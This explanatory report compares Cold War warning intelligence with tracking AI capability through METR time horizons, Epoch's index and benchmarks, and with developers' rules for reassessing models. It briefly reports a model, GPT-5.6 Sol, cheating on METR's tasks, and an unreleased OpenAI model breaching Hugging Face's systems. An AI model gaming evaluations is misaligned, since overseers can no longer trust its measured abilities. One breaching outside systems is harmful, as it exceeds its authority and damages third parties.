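Most famous warning cases are known because an attack surprised someone. Ikani observes that researchers have mainly studied single failures, partly because successes are less visible and often stay secret. A good warning can look like a false alarm afterward if the government's response led the other side to call off the attack.

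False alarms are just as important and harder to count. Suppose two warning offices each study 200 international disputes, of which 10 end in an attack. Both offices warn of 8 of the 10 attacks. The first also raises 24 false alarms, so a quarter of its 32 warnings are correct. The second raises 152, so only 8 of its 160 warnings, or 5 percent, are correct. That is no better than choosing disputes at random, since 5 percent of the disputes end in an attack. A historian who studied only the 10 attacks would rate the two offices equally.

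Grabo mentioned some alarms that came to nothing. For example, after Stalin died in March 1953, American intelligence was briefly on alert in case the new Soviet leaders did something hostile. They turned out to be somewhat less aggressive than Stalin and probably helped to end the Korean War. Grabo did not keep a full count of these alarms. She wrote that most professional warning analysts would rather alert leaders several times in error than miss a real attack.

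This preference can be reasonable. If acting on an alarm costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 when an attack is really coming, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 5 percent. The government could accept up to 19 false alarms for each real one. But this holds only if leaders take the twentieth alarm as seriously as the first, and Israel's experience in 1973 suggests they may not.

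Hindsight also affects the people who give evidence. Grabo warned that even analysts who worked on a crisis tend to think afterward that they saw it more clearly than they did. Her warning applies to her own memories of 1950 too, which she wrote down more than twenty years later. A forecast recorded before the event is much better evidence than a later recollection.

American intelligence made such a forecast before the Six-Day War of June 1967. By the end of May it had stated that Israel was ready to attack successfully with little or no warning, and that there was no sign that Egypt planned to strike first. Israel attacked on June 5 and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. The forecast was excellent, but it is weak evidence that rereading old files helps, because both sides had openly mobilized and everyone already knew war was possible.

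## Tracking AI capability across many releases

Written forecasts are easier to find for artificial intelligence than for war, because researchers publish trend lines that anyone can compare with the next model. Journalists seldom make this comparison. Reviewers have a few days to try a new model, and they usually judge it against the previous one and the company's promises. Each release can then look like a small step, as each year's exercise near Varnia's river did.

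### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people expected a leap. Within days the critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming." On LessWrong, a forum where people follow AI results closely, discussion turned to the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted there, reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 at 50 percent success, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the earlier model o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, also an earlier model. At 80 percent success, the record had risen only from 20 minutes to 25.

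One reader replied that the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress keeps speeding up. The scenario projected about four hours by the end of 2025, and the reader could not see how any model would reach that. Another reader noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, was about 75 percent, while the scenario projected 85 percent by the end of the month.

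Both readers used a long record, and their criticism of that forecast was fair. But a model can fall short of an aggressive forecast and still be on the older trend. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published on August 20, 2025, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. METR published its GPT-5 estimate 112 days after its o3 estimate, so each doubling time implies a horizon for GPT-5.

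| Pace of doubling | Horizon implied for GPT-5, starting from o3 |
|---|---|
| Every 210 days | 133 minutes |
| Every 185 days | 140 minutes |
| Every 135 days | 164 minutes |
| *METR's estimate* | *137 minutes* |

GPT-5 was therefore very close to the long-run trend. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by then, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

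The calculation depends heavily on two measurements, and both later changed. In January 2026 METR re-estimated its time horizons using more tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes and the one for o3 to 121, which implied a doubling about every 136 days instead of the roughly 195 implied by the August figures. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5, which seemed small in August, may have been fairly large.

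### How METR builds its record

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The current procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI system six times, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve of this form:

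chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for a task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length with a 50 percent chance of success. The August estimates for GPT-5 are an 80 percent chance of success on 25-minute tasks and a 50 percent chance on 137-minute tasks. The same curve implies about a 20 percent chance on 12.5-hour tasks.

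The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the system works on it. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire unfamiliar with the project could finish in two hours. Success also varies considerably among tasks near a system's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of these tasks, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The record's main advantage is that it puts many releases on one scale. The first three estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

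| Model | METR first published an estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 6, 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 19, 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 20, 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Each model's interval overlaps with the next one's, so a reporter who compared neighboring releases could say each time that the improvement was uncertain. Yet the intervals for o3 and Opus 4.6, ten months apart, do not overlap at all. (Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, so comparisons between models are somewhat firmer than the intervals suggest.)

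The record is weakest for the newest models. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the rest were estimates. By May 2026 METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

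On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that this progress was also becoming harder to track. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

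Outside analysts have more confidence in METR's growth rate than in its individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this bias remains untested.

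Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In METR's data, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An analyst who inferred equal progress from equal doubling times would underestimate the later progress.

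### Combining many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. It includes a model only if at least four benchmark scores are available. For each benchmark, the index assumes a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all three from the pattern of results. If the same models take both an old test and a new one, Epoch can work out from their scores how much harder the new test is. The index can then continue after models have solved the old test.

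The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a ten-point gain is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, surpassing GPT-6 Astra's 169.

These scores can change after publication because Epoch recalculates all of them together when it adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier reported a score of 166 for Astra. That single score also obscured the difference between its scores on mathematics (170) and software engineering (164). Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian method, introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. Under this method, Astra has a 72 percent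 chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A daily report might say that Astra "beat" both models, even though the first comparison is much less certain.

The index and the time horizon can serve as a rough check on each other. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. Astra's score of 166 or 169 is 16 to 19 points above GPT-5's, or about three to four doublings. Since GPT-5's revised horizon is 214 minutes, Astra's would be between 33 and 50 hours, which agrees with the work week in METR's latest update. The agreement is encouraging, but both records use tests with clear right answers and could miss the same things.

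The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, keeps records in narrower fields. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unassisted was doubling about every eight months. The institute has also estimated how long a mathematics task models can do without writing out any reasoning. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra was 30 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

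### From under 1 percent to 70 percent

A single benchmark can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI system must work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

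A hypothetical example shows how gradual improvement could produce such a rise. Suppose the best model's capability increases by 1.5 points every month on a scale like Epoch's, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 168 and a steepness of 0.5.

| Month | Capability | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 161 | 3% |
| 4 | 164 | 12% |
| 6 | 167 | 38% |
| 8 | 170 | 73% |
| 10 | 173 | 92% |
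| 12 | 176 | 98% |

Capability rises at the same rate throughout, but the benchmark score barely moves in the first two months, climbs 35 points between months 6 and 8, and then flattens as the test runs out of hard questions. A reporter who followed only this benchmark would describe a plateau, a breakthrough and another plateau. An analyst with results from easier and harder tests could see that capability had risen steadily.

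The actual rise on ARC-AGI-3 may have been less smooth. The curve is only an assumption about how scores behave, and new training methods could have produced a real jump in the skills the test requires. Part of any apparent jump can also come from the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points above its standard result. A record that took the March scores from one setup and the November score from the other would mix changes in capability with the effect of the setup. Counts of Varnia's trains would have the same problem if a second observer were added partway through.

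In March, nobody could have used a cumulative record to predict the date or size of the rise, because the steepness of the curve can't be estimated when every model scores close to zero. But the record could have given readers a reason not to take comfort in the low scores. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, and later models were scoring far higher by the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared. (GPT-6.2 Astra eventually reached 95.8 percent.) A score under 1 percent is about as likely eight months before models master a test as several years before, so by itself it is little help in estimating how much time is left.

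### Detecting a faster pace

A change in the growth rate is harder to detect than growth itself. In two months, the time horizon grows by 22 percent if it doubles every seven months, and by 47 percent if it doubles every 3.6 months. Both increases are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for GPT-5, whose interval extends from about half the central figure to more than twice it. After a year, the slower pace gives a 3.3-fold increase and the faster pace a tenfold one, and these are much easier to tell apart.

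METR's January 2026 figures already pointed to a faster pace. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the old set of tasks. From 2024 onward, the new estimate was 89 days, with no interval given. METR warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Another reading of the same data, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which models improve through trial and feedback. The 3.6-month doubling time in November also equals a tenfold yearly increase, so the slowdown had not yet started.

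Epoch AI tested four measures for a change in trend around late 2024, when the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Three of the measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, showed an acceleration. Companies had deliberately trained models in those fields, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. That is too little for a reliable test, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a general speedup.

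One estimate concerns models that the public cannot use. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reviewed internal data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

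Mowshowitz acknowledges that released models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with a single step up, at Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026. Including unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to maintain and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People in the field had expected less; Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

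### How forecasts based on the record did

Forecasters who extended the long-run trend also tended to underestimate progress. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50 percent horizon would be at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR published its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The work-week horizon reported in November is close to Cotra's 80th percentile.

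A forecast of the length of tasks that models could complete without written reasoning proved too low. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to make a median forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the test was close to saturation, but even its lower end exceeds the forecast for 2028. A trend line fitted to seven years of data gives little weight to one fast recent year, so relying on a long record can delay recognition of a change in pace.

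In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

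Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but one was far too low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. A large error in the score can reflect a small error in timing, because scores can rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. On the invented benchmark above, going from 32 to 94 percent takes seven points of capability, or less than five months. Forecasters may do better to predict when models will reach a given score than what they will score on a given date.

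Todd's review is useful evidence because people made the forecasts in advance, but it covers only one period of fast progress. Someone who always predicted rapid progress would have scored well, just as someone who always predicted peace would have in the CIA's trials. Only a slowdown would show which forecasters could recognize a change in either direction.

### What test scores leave out

METR's chart is easy to overread. It does not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists citing it as proof that machines will soon match most human skills, and people worried about AI safety citing it as evidence of approaching disaster. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a system that succeeds half the time may still be unreliable. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon,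 which has followed a similar trend at a lower level, but it does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

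A test that overstates AI capability could still measure the pace of change if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant. Naam's finding about growth is therefore the more serious objection, though it covers only four months at one company. An office tracking AI would want to keep a separate series for real work and avoid treating an increase in one series as proof of an equal increase in the other.

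### What would count as an indicator

Grabo's indicators are steps that analysts list in advance, whereas a trend line records what has already happened. A threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, comes close to such an indicator. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Capability must be advancing, or the company must expect it to advance, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

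Cotra worked out what else should be true if the first condition holds because of AI. Capability depends on both the amount of computing used for training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing grows at its usual rate, methods must improve by more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing for experiments. A simple model gives the two equal weight:

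rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. Better methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that the required increase in labor might now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about twelvefold.

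In Patton's terms, a large increase in researchers' effective labor is a step that *must* occur before AI can double the pace of progress. Its absence would be good evidence against an AI-driven acceleration. The size of the increase needed depends on the model. If labor accounted for three-quarters of the result instead of half, a 2.5- to 4.3-fold increase would be enough at the start. Staff may also overestimate how much faster they work, so their reports can indicate a speedup but don't measure it.

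Other indicators could be easier for outsiders to observe. The nearest equivalent of Grabo's military hardware is the supply of AI chips. Epoch estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If capability improved faster while computing grew at a steady or slower rate, something other than added computing would have to explain the acceleration. It would also help to track whether people can still review the code and research that AI systems produce. If output grows much faster than the time spent reviewing it, companies may be relying on work that nobody has properly checked.

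### Where the military comparison fails

Grabo's analysts watched particular governments for signs of an attack, but many developers are advancing AI capability, and there is usually no attack date to watch for. A model may help one person find a software flaw, help another exploit it, and speed up the next model's development at the same time, so analysts have to choose which consequence they are warning about. Even a written threshold does not give a clear date. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it.

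AI development also has no good equivalent of an army standing down, because a company that withdraws a model still knows how to build it. So a month with few releases is even weaker evidence of safety than a quiet week on a border.

AI developers publish much of what a military opponent would hide, including test scores and descriptions of their models, but what they publish is often selective. Epoch notes that companies may report the results that make their models look good or train with particular benchmarks in mind. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The model being tested can also produce misleading results. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated on tests, so its time horizon could not be determined. Such cheating need not be intended to mislead analysts, as a government's false reports are, since a model may simply have found an easier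 way to get a high score.

Public information about AI capability is incomplete, because companies have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones. METR's chart covers public models and orders them by release date, which may be long after a company began using a model for its own research. Grabo would have recognized this as a file arranged by when news arrived. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic had been under way for about a year when the public learned of it in November 2026. Investigators could date it only because Anthropic let them see its internal records, and Anthropic also decided which of those records to make public.

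## When small AI improvements call for a new safety assessment

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A full assessment takes too much work to repeat for every minor update, so developers need a rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new one. A rule that compares each model only with the one before it has the same flaw as the moving average of Varnia's supply trains.

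### Five gains of 1.4 times

Suppose a developer must fully assess any model that is at least four times as capable as its predecessor on some agreed measure. It fully assesses one model and then releases five more, each 1.4 times as capable as the last.

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
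| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |

If each release is compared with a fixed reference point, the fifth requires an assessment and then becomes the new reference. Comparing each release with the previous one would never require an assessment, even after fifty releases.

For this to work, the reference must be the last model that had a full assessment. If the developer gives release 3 a quick check and then uses it as the new reference, release 5 is only about twice as capable as the reference and doesn't require a new assessment.

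### The first rules

METR proposed written safety policies for AI developers in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. Early policies often measured change in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute increases ninefold.

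In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major breakthrough in methods. In its original framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic measured both from the last fully assessed model, so five successive gains of 1.4 times would have counted together as a more than fivefold increase.

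The time limits covered improvements that hardly change effective compute. A developer can make a finished model more capable by training it further, writing better prompts or giving it tools.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the limit at three months. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. It extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. That argument is reasonable, since a rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is.

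But a time limit allows more progress between assessments when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that pace it triples in six months, so the six-month limit would require an assessment before the fourfold rule did. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, quadrupling in less than four months and growing ninefold by the six-month limit.

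### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current on December 2, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models did. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its published risk analyses. It has 30 days to publish an analysis for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks.

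The policy does not put a number on "significantly." An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, is enough to add that model to the comparison. The reference point can therefore move up with each release, and a series of small gains might never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover all public models at least every six months, but Anthropic now relies more on scheduled reviews than it did under the fourfold rule.

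Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures changes to a model against the last version that had a full assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. After further training, it compares the updated model with that assessed version, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. The framework no longer includes the sixfold and three-month figures, and Google does not say why in its list of past versions.

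Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below the capability levels it considers dangerous, to flag models that could reach those levels before their next full assessment. If Google concludes that a model has passed an alert threshold but is still far from the dangerous level, it may raise the threshold. That could be sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but repeated changes could make a steady rise in capability look normal. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomed the update overall but objected that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

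OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not cover. Because this standard is fixed, it does not matter how many small steps a model took to reach it. But the framework's examples include incremental updates only if their gains are unexpectedly large. Five modest, expected gains could escape attention unless somebody also checked the total.

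OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. A safety assessment required only at public release would have come after the breach.

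OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power during use can be grounds for an update. For its most capable models, the developer must send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

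The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A newly released model can serve as the reference only if it has been through the full process, which prevents a developer from using the lighter process for a long series of models, each compared only with the one before. The new model's scores on relevant tests can exceed the reference's by no more than a negligible margin. A gain of 1.4 times would normally be too large.

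| Current rule | Reference point | What counts as a change | Regular review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Significantly greater capability or, for internal models, risk | Every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google, version 3.1 | The last fully assessed version | A material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risks | No fixed interval | Internal governance bodies |
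| OpenAI, version 2 | Dangerous capability levels that existing safeguards do not cover | A plausible chance of reaching one | No fixed interval | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| EU Code | The developer's last report, or a fully assessed reference model | Material changes in capability, tools or use | Every 6 months for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |

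### When developers reassessed and when they declined

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, less than three months after Opus 4. The company said the new model had exceeded neither the fourfold limit nor the six-month limit, so its policy did not require a full assessment. It ran some of the tests anyway. The rule worked as intended because Anthropic had fully assessed Opus 4 and would still compare the next model with it.

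OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1 in April 2025 is harder to evaluate. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get its own system card. OpenAI may still have tested it thoroughly, but outsiders could not check how much it differed from the last model with a published assessment.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This made Opus 4.5 a fixed reference point for later models. Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, although it had determined that this model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgments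 than it liked.

The clearest case of accumulated change came that November. One test in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is whether the pace of progress has doubled from a baseline covering at least three model generations. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two documents are consistent because Anthropic based the decision in the filing on expected future models and "our overall rate of progress." Reviewers who considered each model separately could have cleared every one and missed the acceleration.

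The decision may have come late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had put the acceleration at less than twofold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The estimates were far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that treats the two figures differently needs a margin below the limit.

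Meeting the threshold also has fewer automatic consequences than its name suggests. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. It must also pursue the safety goals in its published roadmap, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat these as hard commitments. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. His essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. It is unclear how much the threshold decision influenced the delay.

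### What to measure, and how often

Effective compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in their biology or hacking skills, and a developer can improve a system without training a new model. Suppose three releases bring a combined gain of 2.7 times, and new tools then make the latest model 1.5 times as useful for a dangerous task. The system is now about 4.1 times as capable as the one the developer assessed, but a rule based on training alone would count only the gain of 2.7 times. The developer has to test the model with the tools and prompts that people will use.

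Measuring capability directly avoids this problem, but only while the tests can still detect improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the report of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based tests were already saturated. A fixed reference point is therefore of little use unless the developer keeps adding harder tests and runs them on both the old and new models.

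To avoid unnecessary work, Google requires a new safety assessment only when a change threatens the reasons for accepting the model's risks. A model that has improved only at writing poetry, for example, doesn't need another biological weapons assessment. But somebody has to examine the change to know whether it matters. Google can do this with shorter versions of its danger tests, if those tests are sensitive enough to detect a real problem.

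Cost is a stronger reason to avoid assessing every release than to avoid adding up gains across releases. If a developer released a model every month, each 1.4 times as capable as the last, and assessed them all, it would carry out 12 full assessments a year. If it instead did a full assessment only when a model was at least four times as capable as the last one fully assessed, it would carry out two or three, and it could run cheap automated tests on the other releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar division between automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases and slower "deep dives" by experts.

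Regular reviews can also become a formality, as the old Watch Committee's Friday report sometimes nearly did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) ran to 186 pages, and a document of that length may get little scrutiny if each edition reaches the same conclusion. This edition, however, raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned AI systems from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A rule based only on gains in capability would not catch a gap like this, because a safeguard can fail while the model stays the same.

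Outside reviewers make it harder for a developer to repeat its previous conclusion without re-examining it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Six months later, Anthropic still rated that risk as low, but METR had access to the private report and could check the figures behind the rating.
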